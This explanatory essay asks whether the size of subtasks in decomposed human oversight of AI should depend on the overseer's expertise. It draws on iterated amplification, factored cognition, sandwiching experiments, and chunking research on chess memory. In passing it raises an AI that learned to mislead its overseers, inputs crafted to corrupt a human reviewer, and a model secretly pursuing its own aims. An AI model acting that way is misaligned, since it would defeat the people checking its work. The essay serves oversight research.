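# Does the right size of a subtask for human oversight of AI depend on the overseer's expertise?

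## The question, and how plans for AI oversight set the size of a piece

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people called overseers judge whether an AI system's output is acceptable, either to train the system or to decide whether to use its work. As AI systems take on longer and more technical work, one overseer often cannot judge a whole output at once. Many proposals therefore use decomposition, which splits the output, or the task behind it, into pieces that overseers judge separately. Researchers have written a good deal about how to split the work but much less about who will judge the pieces.

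Suppose an AI writes a 200-line analysis of hospital records to predict which patients will return within thirty days. A statistician and a generalist who can read code but never studied statistics must each judge whether it is sound. Near the top, the script picks the twenty measurements that correlate best with readmission across all the patients. A hundred lines further down, it divides the patients into two groups, fits a model on one group and reports the model's accuracy on the other. Each step looks ordinary by itself, but together they inflate the reported accuracy, because the script used the test group's data to choose the measurements. This is a cross-piece error, meaning one that shows only when someone compares two pieces. If each reader gets a single block of ten lines, the generalist can probably follow it, but neither reader can catch the error. If they get all 200 lines,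 the statistician may spot it quickly, while the generalist may be lost by line 60.

Piece size here means the number of related elements an overseer must consider together to judge one piece. It depends only loosely on length, since one dense formula can be larger in this sense than fifty lines of routine file handling. The question is whether "simple enough to judge" describes the piece, the overseer, or the two together.

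### Two plans for splitting the work

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks that no single person can judge, such as setting economic policy. A human receives a question, poses subquestions to several copies of the current AI over a fixed number of rounds, and then composes a final answer. The developers train the AI to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved AI. At first the AI answers at random, so the human works more or less alone. Once the AI has learned simple answers, the human can use them to build slightly better ones. To compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, the human might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, and then split cost into construction and maintenance. When the material is too long to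 read, such as a hundred-page design document, the human looks only at small parts of it. Christiano and colleagues hope that the questions shrink until each depends on a few isolated facts.

Splitting stops where the human can answer unaided, so the size of the smallest piece depends on who the human is. The 2018 experiments could not show how much this matters, because they covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues state that the results do not show whether people can decompose real tasks. They also say that the AI can still learn from ten copies working together even if those copies do only 10% better than one. A badly chosen piece size might then slow the method down without making it fail.

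The non-profit Ought worked on a closely related idea. Its introductory project page, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes at a computer can answer many questions, but not one about a branch of physics they have never encountered. The person is then allowed to delegate to 100 equally able assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each, and every assistant can delegate to 100 more, which adds ten thousand people. Factored cognition is the attempt to solve hard problems this way, through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who never see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk, describes how the work is organised. Each question opens a workspace where one user can reply, take notes or ask sub-questions, and each sub-question goes to a different user. Users know only what arrives with the question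 and with the answers to their own sub-questions.

Both plans need pieces that some human can judge, but both are vague about which human. Ought limits a piece to fifteen minutes of work, yet a physicist will get through much more physics in that time than a lawyer will. The talk's example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who had worked through the earlier chapters would bring concepts and habits that no fifteen-minute worker has, and the speaker admitted to not knowing quite how to replace them. That reader has domain knowledge, which is knowledge of a subject, including what counts as correct in it. Later, to simplify teaching a program to imitate the workers, the speaker pretends that "all humans are essentially identical" and calls this obviously false.

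*AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, lists equal background knowledge among the simplifying conditions for such schemes and expresses doubt that it holds. One of its examples is the online chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 1999 against a large crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. The game shows that many weaker judges can lose to one strong one. But the crowd voted on whole moves, so the game is only weak evidence of what would have happened if each amateur had judged a small part of the position.

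### How much one overseer sees

Two quite different pictures of the overseer emerged from discussion of iterated amplification in 2018. One is a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only very small queries drawn from a fixed, finite set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ is the number of possible two-word phrases (10⁴ × 10⁴), and even 10³⁰ allows only about seven words. The limit is this tight for security, because a long input might contain something that corrupts the person reading it, such as a misleading argument or a threat, and that person could then pass the corruption on through the system. If the set is small enough, designers can hope to verify that no input in it does this.

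A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as that time allows. The argument for this design is that people know more than they can explain. Someone who translates full sentences well may translate fragments badly, because part of the skill depends on seeing the whole sentence. High-bandwidth overseers can still use that kind of skill and their common sense, but they are exposed to manipulation.

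The choice between these designs largely determines whether an overseer's expertise can matter at all. The 2018 talk gives the example of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A judge who reads the language can answer directly. For a language that none of the judges knows, Ought suggested breaking comprehension into a great many small steps that make little use of the judges' own grasp of language. Similarly, a statistician who sees only two words of an analysis can make almost no use of their expertise. The speaker guessed that the right message size is at least slightly larger than the one or two sentences used in the examples, and wanted experiments with people to inform the choice.

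So whether expertise affects piece size is an open question mainly towards the high-bandwidth end. The security argument also favours small pieces for a reason unrelated to comprehension. Experts might judge large pieces better and still be safer with small ones if the AI that wrote the pieces had learned to mislead.

### Sandwiching, and pieces that stay hard

To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need cases where somebody can still check the result. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out a design for this. Researchers choose a task at which specialists succeed but both unaided non-experts and the model on its own fail. The non-experts then try to get good work out of the model without the specialists' help. Afterwards, researchers use the specialists' knowledge to check how well the non-experts did. The design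 has become known as sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups of people.

The first trial tested participants on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and on a timed version of QuALITY, which asks about long texts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided. However, *AGISF Week 4* reports that the non-experts in this experiment were often highly confident in false answers.

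The two tests are hard for people for different reasons. A participant who fails an MMLU question on medicine usually lacks domain knowledge, and cutting the question into smaller parts will not supply it. On QuALITY, participants are limited by how much text they can take in within the time, so smaller pieces might well help. A statistician and a generalist can differ in what they know or in how much they can take in. Researchers cannot tell which difference matters for piece size from a sandwiching experiment that only compares non-experts with specialists on a fixed task. They would have to vary the size as well.

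Some pieces may stay hard to judge however finely a task is divided. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making sure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Such research would end in an overall estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. One piece of that estimate might be judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is secretly pursuing its own aims. An overseer can check the experiment's code and statistics separately but must still judge its relevance, on which competent people disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight plans, including iterated amplification, assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on every piece. They expect this assumption to fail for some pieces.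 They think decomposition remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole task, but they call it an open question how far alignment research meets that condition.

The condition is sensible, but it doesn't specify who should find the piece easier. A generalist may find a ten-line block easier than the full script, while a statistician may find it harder because they need to know what the other 190 lines do with its result. Easier pieces also don't guarantee a better overall verdict. If an overseer judges each of ten pieces correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a sound analysis gets through without a false alarm only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone who correctly clears 70% of sound analyses by reading them whole would clear fewer by judging the pieces, though they might catch more real faults.

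For further research, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's verdict as the ground truth. Difficulty then depends on who is judging, at least for the task as a whole.

### Three answers

The usual explanation for why a statistician might be able to take in a larger piece starts with working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information. It has room for only a few separate items, but what counts as one item depends on what the person has learned. Practice binds several elements into a chunk that takes up a single place (the next section covers chunking theory in more detail). Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, give the word "Dog" as an example: a beginner in English may have to hold three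 letters, while a fluent reader holds one word. They count fifteen elements that a novice must process together to understand how to solve 3x = 9, and fewer for someone who already knows the procedure. In the hospital script, the statistician may see "choose predictors, then test" as one familiar pattern with a familiar flaw. Chen and colleagues write about learning, so their account makes it plausible that experts can judge larger pieces, but it doesn't show that experts find more errors in them.

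One answer to the title question is that the task alone determines the right size. This view could be based on Campbell's 1988 review of task complexity, which traces complexity to four attributes of the task. Chen and colleagues summarise these as the number of ways to reach an outcome, the number of outcomes wanted, the conflicts among outcomes, and how clear the connections are. None of the four describes the person, so the hospital script would get the same score whoever reads it.

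Another answer is that a piece is small enough when it feels manageable to the person judging it. Some definitions of complexity are similar, such as one Chen and colleagues mention that counts only the components a person sees as relevant to a solution. The remaining answer is that size depends on the task in relation to what the person knows. Chen and colleagues take this view and call complexity "an amalgam" of the material and the knowledge of the person processing it. They appear to be in a minority, since the survey they cite found 24 definitions of task complexity, only two of which refer to prior knowledge.

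An experiment could distinguish between these answers. Researchers would plant errors in AI outputs, cut the outputs into pieces of several sizes, give them to people whose domain knowledge they had measured, and count the errors found and the false alarms. Everyone would need the same instructions, because changing the instructions for the same material changes the task and its complexity, as *Beyond Psychometrics*, an article on problem solving, points out. For example, checking whether a block of code runs is a smaller job than checking whether its conclusion follows.

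If the task determines the best piece size, statisticians and generalists should both do best at the same size, even if the statisticians find more errors at every size. If it depends on how hard the work feels to the overseer, the best size should follow people's own reports of difficulty, even among people who know equally much, and overseers who choose their own piece size should do better than those who are assigned one. The confident wrong answers in the 2022 trial are weak evidence against this second answer, though people who misjudge whether they are right can still be fairly good at telling when they are overloaded.

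If the relational answer is right, the best size changes with the overseer's knowledge of a domain, but only within that domain. A statistician who does best with a whole script should need smaller pieces when the AI's output is a commercial lease. If the same people did best with large pieces in every subject, general ability or a habit of careful reading would explain the result better than expertise. Expertise could also make the best size smaller. Experts who read in large units might skip over a wrong detail inside one, and so find more errors when given smaller pieces, even though they understand the whole.

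## What theories of chunking predict about piece size

If the right piece size depends on what an overseer knows, knowledge must let a person consider more at once. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this, mostly to explain why experts remember so much material from their own field. Their theories differ on whether experts still have a fixed limit and on what a person loses by seeing material in parts.

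### How a person learns and uses a chunk

William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed chunking theory in 1973 after studying chess players. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, gives approximate times for its steps. When someone keeps meeting the same group of elements, they store the group in long-term memory as one unit, called a chunk. Storing a chunk takes about eight seconds. They also learn to find it again through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on features, like the questions in a guide to identifying birds. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds. If every test had two outcomes and the net were evenly balanced, 17 tests could pick out one chunk from 100,000 (2¹⁷ ≈ 131,000) in less than a fifth of a second.

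Once the person recognises the chunk, short-term memory holds only a label for it, which takes up one place however many elements the chunk contains. The person can use the label to retrieve the details from long-term memory. A chunk can also prompt an action. A statistician who recognises "choose predictors, then test" in the hospital script may immediately think of checking which patients each step used. For finding errors, that prompt could matter more than the space the chunk saves in short-term memory.

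Chunking theorists estimate that an expert has between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks and needs at least ten years to acquire them, so a briefing can't give a generalist a statistician's expertise. At eight seconds per chunk, someone who spends five minutes reading an AI's script could form at most 37 new ones. Those might cover the names of the variables and what the main steps do, but little of the background knowledge needed to recognize a suspicious step.

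### How many chunks a person can hold

George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks in memory, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate was about four. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the difference between counting digits and counting chunks. Most people can hold about seven unrelated digits, such as 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. The twelve digits in 911 007 101 123 form only four chunks, at least for someone who knows the American emergency number and James Bond. Capacity also varies with the material, from around eight digits to one or two shaded cubes.

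Part of the gap between the estimates comes from rehearsal, the silent repetition that keeps words in memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Cowan and a colleague prevented rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. When people could rehearse and had to recall the words in strict order, the limit looked more like eight words than a fixed number of chunks.

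The dispute is still open. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared two tasks that had given different estimates of capacity. In one, participants see an array of coloured squares and then judge whether a square has changed colour, which often gives an estimate of three or four. In the other, which had given an estimate of about six, they learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features and then respond to figures that combine several of them. In the new experiments, the key-pressing estimate was only one unit higher than the squares estimate when participants saw the squares for 120 milliseconds. Morra and colleagues conclude that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that following the procedure takes up one unit in the squares task. An overseer also has to keep a procedure in mind, such as the rule they are checking, so the lower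 figure is probably the better guide to how much room is left for the material.

People who go over the limit may still remember the separate items. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave participants word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word at a time. With longer lists, they increasingly confused the correct word with others on the list, but they very rarely chose a word that had not been there. An overloaded reader of the hospital script might remember that it uses two sets of patients but mix up which step used which set, which would be enough to hide the error.

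These tasks take the material away before people respond, whereas an overseer can look back at the page. Being able to look back solves much of the storage problem, but a short sentence can still be hard to understand while it is in view. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The reader must work out who saw, who met and who slept all together. Halford and colleagues argue that the limit is on how many related variables a person can consider at once, and that it is about four.

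They also asked 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction relates three causes to one outcome, so the most common answer also implies four variables. These are self-reports, and the question was rough. But all 30 had experience with interactions, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the limit when the material can't be chunked.

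### Whether experts have a largest piece

Chunking theory predicts that the largest piece a person can take in is the number of chunks they can hold multiplied by the size of each chunk. Experts have larger chunks, so they can take in larger pieces, but there is still a limit. The theory also implies that dividing an output makes it harder to review, even when one expert sees every piece. As the expert moves on, new chunks displace the old ones, and the expert keeps only what they had time to store in long-term memory. This looks too pessimistic, since strong chess players forget little of a position when another task interrupts them.

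Gobet and Simon published template theory in 1996, partly to deal with such results. They proposed that the chunks an expert uses most develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the parts that vary. Filling a slot takes less than a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes a chess template as a configuration of perhaps twelve pieces plus slots, each of which can hold a piece, a square or a familiar chunk. A statistician might have a template for prediction studies, with slots for the patients, the measurements, the way of dividing the data and the accuracy score. Much of the hospital script could then fit into one or two places in short-term memory. But if the AI solved the problem in an unusual way, the template wouldn't fit, and the statistician would have to rely on small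 chunks again and would need smaller pieces.

Ericsson and Kintsch's 1995 theory of long-term working memory suggests that experts could handle even larger pieces. They proposed that experts learn to store information in long-term memory quickly, together with cues they can recreate later to retrieve it. Ericsson and Delaney (2012), in *Long-Term Working Memory as an Alternative to Capacity Models of Working Memory*, write that the amount a person can keep accessible for a task "is not limited by a fixed capacity". If so, there is no fixed limit on the size of piece an expert can handle in their own field. Splitting the work would also do less harm if the same expert saw every piece, because they could recall line 20 of the script while reading line 120. This benefit would be lost in a scheme like Ought's, where different people judge different pieces.

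The skill is quite narrow, however. Ericsson and Delaney describe it as one that people acquire to meet the demands of particular tasks within a domain. Delaney mentions a woman with no chess experience who learned in 50 hours to memorise positions well enough to put the pieces back on a board, but not to play. Similarly, a statistician who writes analyses every day could have trouble remembering other people's analyses in a form that helps with checking them. On the other hand, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat understanding a text as expert performance. If so, most educated adults may have this kind of memory for ordinary prose, and a generalist might be able to review a much larger piece of an AI's written summary than of its code.

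Gobet judges that template theory fits the chess evidence best, but Gobet is one of its two creators and so is not neutral. Among other objections, Gobet says that Ericsson and Kintsch give no times for storing information, which makes their theory hard to test. Delaney, who has worked with Ericsson, agrees that some of their theory's predictions are unclear and suggests that psychologists may need both theories, or a new one that replaces them.

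All three theories imply that experts can handle larger pieces in their own field, but none gives a size in lines or elements. The theories were also developed to explain how people remember chess positions, digits and text, whereas an overseer has to notice when something is wrong. A person can hold a large piece in mind without noticing an error in it.

### Chunking and segmentation

Halford and colleagues describe two ways for a person to bring a complex idea within the limit. The first, chunking, turns several variables into one. Velocity, for example, is distance divided by time, which makes three variables, but a driver who reads 60 km/h from a dial has to think about only one. To work out how velocity would change if the distance rose and the time fell, the driver would have to unpack the chunk and consider all three variables again.

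Chunks can also contain other chunks. A student can define acceleration using two velocities and a time, and then define force using mass and acceleration, without ever considering more than four variables at once. At every level, a person can relate a chunk to other things but can't inspect the relations inside it until they unpack it. So a chunk that makes a large piece manageable can also hide an error in how the chunk's own elements fit together.

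Segmentation, the other method, breaks a task into steps that a person takes one after another, as when adding long numbers column by column. Decomposition for AI oversight is a form of segmentation in which different people may take different steps. Some relations are lost when split. Halford and colleagues suggest testing for this by splitting the relation, joining the parts again, and checking whether the result matches the original.

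Their example starts with three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These can be split into two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Joining the lists by game gives back exactly the three facts, so the split loses nothing. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the first list doesn't change, but the second now has soccer at both places. Joining them then produces a claim that wasn't among the facts, that John played soccer at the school. Someone who had only the two lists could not tell that this claim was unsupported, even if they checked every entry.

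The hospital script passes a version of this test if each piece comes with a note of which patients it used. Someone who compares the notes can then see that the script used the same patients to choose the measurements and to test accuracy. Without the notes, dividing the script hides this error. Whoever divides it therefore needs enough statistical knowledge to know that it matters which patients each piece used. Halford and colleagues similarly argue that people can plan their own segmentation only if they can represent how the parts of the task relate. A generalist who can't follow the whole script may also be unable to divide it well.

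People who can neither chunk nor segment a task can fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing an experiment with three interacting causes only two causes at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, but the analyst would miss any effect that depends on all three together. An overloaded overseer might similarly judge most outputs sensibly but miss the errors that depend on the most complex relations. Their average accuracy could then look quite good even though the pieces were too large for them.

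### Counting the elements in a piece

To apply these theories, researchers need a way to measure piece size. Cognitive load theory, which describes how the limits of working memory affect learning, uses element interactivity. This is the number of elements that a person must consider together because each affects the meaning of the others. A large amount of material can have low element interactivity. For example, someone memorising a long list of chemical symbols can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about hydrogen. Similarly, in AI oversight, a manager can divide the job of checking whether 200 cited papers exist almost anywhere without losing information.

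Chen and colleagues count the elements for a novice who is learning to solve a/b = c for a:

| Step | New elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the symbols of a/b = c | 5 | 5 |
| Note the goal, to solve for a | 1 | 6 |
| Remove the denominator b by multiplying the left side by b, which gives ab/b | 4 | 10 |
| Multiply the right side by b to keep the sides equal | 3 | 13 |
| Read the symbols of ab/b = cb | 7 | 20 |
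| Cancel b on the left side, which leaves a on its own | 7 | 27 |
| Accept a = cb as the solution | 1 | 28 |

For an expert who already knows the whole procedure, they put the count at one.

The counting rules are loose, and Chen and colleagues apply them differently in their two examples. For 3x = 9, they reach 15 by counting only the written symbols in the three lines of the solution. Counting a/b = c the same way would give 16 (5 + 7 + 4) instead of 28. They call the counts estimates, say that only very large differences are likely to show up in experiments, and note that most of the work concerns well-structured tasks such as mathematics. A researcher could probably use the method to sort pieces of an AI's output into small and large, but not to distinguish ten elements from twelve.

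Counts for learners may also exaggerate the load on an overseer. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, hold that a person fully understands something only when they can process all its interacting elements at once. But Chen and colleagues point out that novices studying a finished solution can concentrate on a few elements at a time, whereas novices solving the problem themselves have to search for each move. An overseer also receives finished work, so they can check that each line follows from the one before without holding all 28 elements in mind, though they might then miss a fault in the overall approach.

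Knowledge can also increase the count. *Can prior knowledge increase task complexity* (Endres, Lovell and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which people with more knowledge experience a higher load. According to a summary by the Crowther Centre, this happens particularly when a question is trickier than it looks. In the hospital script, a generalist may see the choice of twenty measurements as one routine step, while the statistician also thinks about where the patients came from and what the later test will use. The statistician's load is higher because they have noticed more of the problem. An overseer who reports a low load may therefore have either mastered the material or missed what is difficult about it.

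### An illustration with 24 elements

An example with invented numbers shows how chunk size could affect the number of pieces. Suppose an AI's output has 24 interacting elements and every overseer can hold four chunks in mind. A novice who fits 1.5 elements into each chunk on average can consider 6 elements at once (4 × 1.5), so they need four pieces, which means three cuts. An expert who fits four elements into each chunk can consider 16 at once (4 × 4), so they need only two pieces and one cut.

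Now suppose each cut has a 10% chance of hiding a deciding relation, meaning one that determines whether the output is sound. If the cuts are independent, the novice's division loses at least one such relation with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. For the expert's division the figure is 10%. The results change if working memory has fewer or more places:

| Chunks held | Novice: pieces | Novice: chance of a loss | Expert: pieces | Expert: chance of a loss |
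|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 41% | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% | 2 | 10% |
| 7 | 3 | 19% | 1 | 0% |

The expert does better in every row, whether Miller or Cowan was right. The size of the expert's advantage, and whether the expert needs the task split, depend on which of them was right.

Where the cuts fall can matter more than how many there are. If someone who understood the output placed the novice's three cuts so that each had only a 1% chance of hiding a deciding relation, the total risk would fall to about 3%, which is lower than the expert's risk from one careless cut. An organisation with few experts might therefore gain more by having them divide the work than judge it, provided the novices know enough to judge the pieces.

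The model overstates the expert's advantage in one respect, because it assumes that every relation within a piece is visible. A set of 16 elements contains 120 pairs. If the expert holds them as four chunks of four, 24 of those pairs (20%) lie inside a chunk, where the expert can't inspect them without unpacking the chunk. A novice who holds six elements as two pairs and two single elements has 15 pairs, and two of them (13%) lie inside a chunk. The expert's larger pieces therefore lose fewer relations at the cuts but may hide more of them inside chunks. Which effect is larger depends on how often experts unpack what they read.

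### Pieces that no cut makes small enough

The model also relies on the assumption that anyone who can hold a piece in mind can judge it. Someone could reduce the error in the hospital script to two statements: the script chose its measurements using all the patients, and it then measured accuracy on some of the same patients. A generalist can easily hold both in mind and still see nothing wrong, because they don't know that reusing patients this way inflates the measured accuracy. This lack of knowledge is a separate limit from the load limit that chunking theories describe. Smaller pieces would not supply the missing knowledge, just as they would not for a medical question on MMLU.

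How much knowledge a piece requires depends partly on what kind of check is available. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about university mathematics, argues that checking takes less competence than doing the work only where a quick, bounded check exists. One example is an eigenvector, a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. Someone without the training to find an eigenvector can still confirm one with arithmetic. If the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the AI proposes the vector (1, 1), multiplying them gives (3, 3), which is three times the original vector, so the answer is right.

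Other judgements have no such check. An AI might model a population's growth as exponential, so that it keeps accelerating, or as logistic, so that it levels off. Osano argues that deciding which model is appropriate takes about as much competence as building it, and often more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. An overseer who doesn't know what limits the population's growth has no basis for judging the choice, and dividing it further would not help, since it may already fit into a single sentence.

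Osano argues this but does not measure how well people oversee AI. The closest evidence Osano gives is a 2003 study of undergraduates judging whether supposed proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on surface features such as format and the use of symbols. Whether a check needs real competence can also depend on how the AI writes its work. Osano lists the validity of a proof step among the judgements that do need it, which is true of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. If the AI writes the proof in a formal language, software called a proof assistant can check each step. The overseer then has to judge only whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people wanted to prove, though this still takes domain knowledge.

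Experts can sometimes turn an open judgement into a bounded check for other people as well. A statistician could give the generalist a rule that no step before the final test may use the test patients. The generalist could then find the error in the hospital script by looking up which patients each step used, which smaller pieces alone could not make possible. But the rule covers only the kind of error the statistician thought of. Someone with the statistician's knowledge might also notice an error that nobody had written a rule for.

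Researchers could separate the two limits by showing generalists the same planted error in smaller and smaller pieces of the work, always keeping the two conflicting steps together. If the generalists came close to the statisticians' detection rate as the pieces shrank, load would be the main obstacle. If they still missed the error when shown only the two conflicting steps, they would lack the knowledge to spot it and would need a rule, some training or a more expert colleague.

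## Memory experiments: how much more experts hold at once

Psychologists have tested chunking theory since the 1970s, mostly by showing people something briefly and asking them to reproduce it. Many of the experiments use chess, where ratings measure skill and researchers can count exactly how much of a position someone remembers.

### Three players and a five-second look

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The main positions came from about the 21st move of real games, when 24 to 26 pieces remained. On the first attempt, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. The differences were smaller (about 8, 7 and 4) for positions from late in a game, which have fewer pieces and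 less structure. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory but recognised familiar groups of pieces.

To study these groups, Chase and Simon needed to know where one chunk ended and the next began. They had the players copy positions onto a second board while the originals stayed in view. When players placed several pieces without looking back, the pieces usually followed each other within two seconds. When they looked back, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. As a check, they looked at how successive pieces were related. Within a chunk, one piece often defended the next, stood beside it,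 or shared its colour or type, while across a pause such relations were little more common than chance would predict.

| Positions from the middle of real games | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess pieces recalled correctly | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Average pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average chunks per position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The master's chunks were larger, as the theory predicts, but only about 1.3 times as large as the beginner's. The master also recalled about 1.5 times as many chunks. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because in theory everyone has roughly the same number of places in memory. They suggested that the master might have organised the chunks into a larger structure. The master might also have worked out part of the position from general knowledge. Towards the end of an attempt, players often added pieces one by one where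 they "ought to be", and the master did this most. Chase and Simon tried to exclude these pieces from the count, but it is hard to distinguish a good guess from a memory.

In the copying task, by contrast, the master placed no more pieces per glance than the beginner (2.0 on average for both, and 2.8 for the amateur), but took slightly less time over each glance. This matters for oversight because an overseer can normally see the AI's output while checking it, just as the players could see the board they were copying.

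### Fewer chunks, and much larger ones

Someone who rebuilds a position by hand can pick up only a few pieces at once, so a large chunk might come out as several small ones. The master in the 1973 experiment was also out of practice. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) repeated the experiment with 26 players, including five masters. All the players used a mouse to place each piece on a computer screen. The masters' largest chunk in a position averaged 16.8 pieces, compared with a median of 5 for the master in 1973. In a few cases, everything a player recalled formed a single chunk.

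The players had changed as well as the equipment, so Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, had the same 12 people use both a screen and a physical board. People recalled about the same share of pieces either way, but the masters' largest chunks averaged about 15 pieces on the screen and 7.5 on the physical board. Players at every level averaged fewer than three chunks per position on the screen, while the masters averaged 4.5 on the physical board. Gobet and Clarkson conclude that the limit on how many pieces a hand can hold had broken up large chunks, so the 1973 experiment made chunks look smaller and more numerous than they were. They also count the small number of chunks as evidence against long-term working memory theory, which sets no such limit for experts.

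These chunk sizes call for some caution, because both studies count every piece a player places without a long pause, right or wrong. In Gobet and Clarkson's experiment, novices' largest chunk on the screen averaged 6.3 pieces, but they placed only 17% of about 25 pieces correctly, or roughly four. Some of the pieces in the novices' chunks must therefore have been errors or guesses.

Gobet and Clarkson also asked people to circle the groups they saw on printed boards. For real positions, the circled groups averaged 3.9 pieces and did not grow with skill, while the chunks the same people had used in copying averaged 9.8. Earlier studies had found a closer match between circled groups and copying chunks, and many participants were losing interest by this stage. Still, experts may not be able to report the units they use, which is some reason to doubt that they can mark where an AI's output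 divides naturally.

Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, used a method that doesn't depend on pauses. People saw and recalled each position several times, and a group of pieces counted as a chunk only if they recalled it together on two attempts. The study compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. In real positions, the largest chunk averaged 4.6 pieces for the players and 2.6 for the others. Among the players, the size of the largest chunk correlated .60 with chess rating after controlling for age, while the number of chunks was not significantly related to rating. No masters took part, and the results for real positions come from only two boards per person, so the exact correlation is uncertain. The chunks are much smaller than Gobet's, partly because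 the players were weaker and partly because the definition is stricter. Researchers agree more on the direction of the effect than on the size of experts' chunks.

Gong and colleagues also found that people who didn't know the rules still grouped pieces, mostly by colour, type and closeness. The players' chunks contained about twice as many relations of attack and defence. Similarly, a generalist reading the hospital script might group lines that look alike, while the statistician groups them by what they do to the data.

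Other experiments tested how much an expert can remember from several positions shown in a row. If a master held seven chunks of five pieces, the limit would be 35 pieces, or less than one and a half boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed strong players up to five positions for five seconds each. The percentage they recalled fell as the number of boards rose, but they still recalled more pieces than the original chunking theory allows. One master (Gobet himself, according to Gong and colleagues) gradually learned to reproduce nine boards with over 70% accuracy and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly. Gobet and Simon explain this with templates, the large chunks with slots for details that vary. An expert who judges all the parts of an AI's output in turn might also remember much of the earlier parts, though the decline with each extra board suggests that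 dividing the work would still cause some forgetting.

### What experts keep when the structure is gone

Experts tend to remember even random material from their field better than novices do. The 1973 result for shuffled boards, which seemed to show otherwise, came from three players who each tried to recall four such boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples with 903 people in total and found a correlation of .41 between expertise and memory for random material. Small studies with weak results appeared to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to .29, still clearly above zero. When Sala and Gobet also counted studies that reported too little to calculate a correlation, experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments.

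In Gobet and Simon's 1998 experiment, masters recalled 92% of the pieces from real positions, and the weakest group, strong amateurs, recalled 32%. On random boards, the same groups recalled 19% and 12%. That difference is less than two pieces on a board of 25, and it was not statistically significant even with 26 players, so the 1973 experiment could hardly have revealed it with three. Shuffling the pieces removes most of the expert's advantage, but not all of it, contrary to the conclusion drawn in 1973.

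Sala and Gobet take experts' remaining advantage on shuffled boards as evidence that they recognise small chunks. Shuffling destroys large patterns, but a few small ones still occur by chance, such as two pawns side by side. Experts know more of these small patterns, so they recognise more of them. If they relied only on the overall plan of a position, they should have no advantage, because a shuffled board has no plan. A 1999 study found that stronger players still did better after the researchers accounted for misplaced pieces, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from trying to place more pieces.

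The correlation was .42 for games and .69 for music, where the material was probably less random, since some tests used only five notes with nine possible positions each. It was not statistically significant for sports or for a mixed group of other fields. The six programming samples used the material closest to AI output. In these experiments, people saw the lines of a program in random order, in one case for ten minutes. The correlation was .36, so expertise accounted for about 13% of the variation in recall (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

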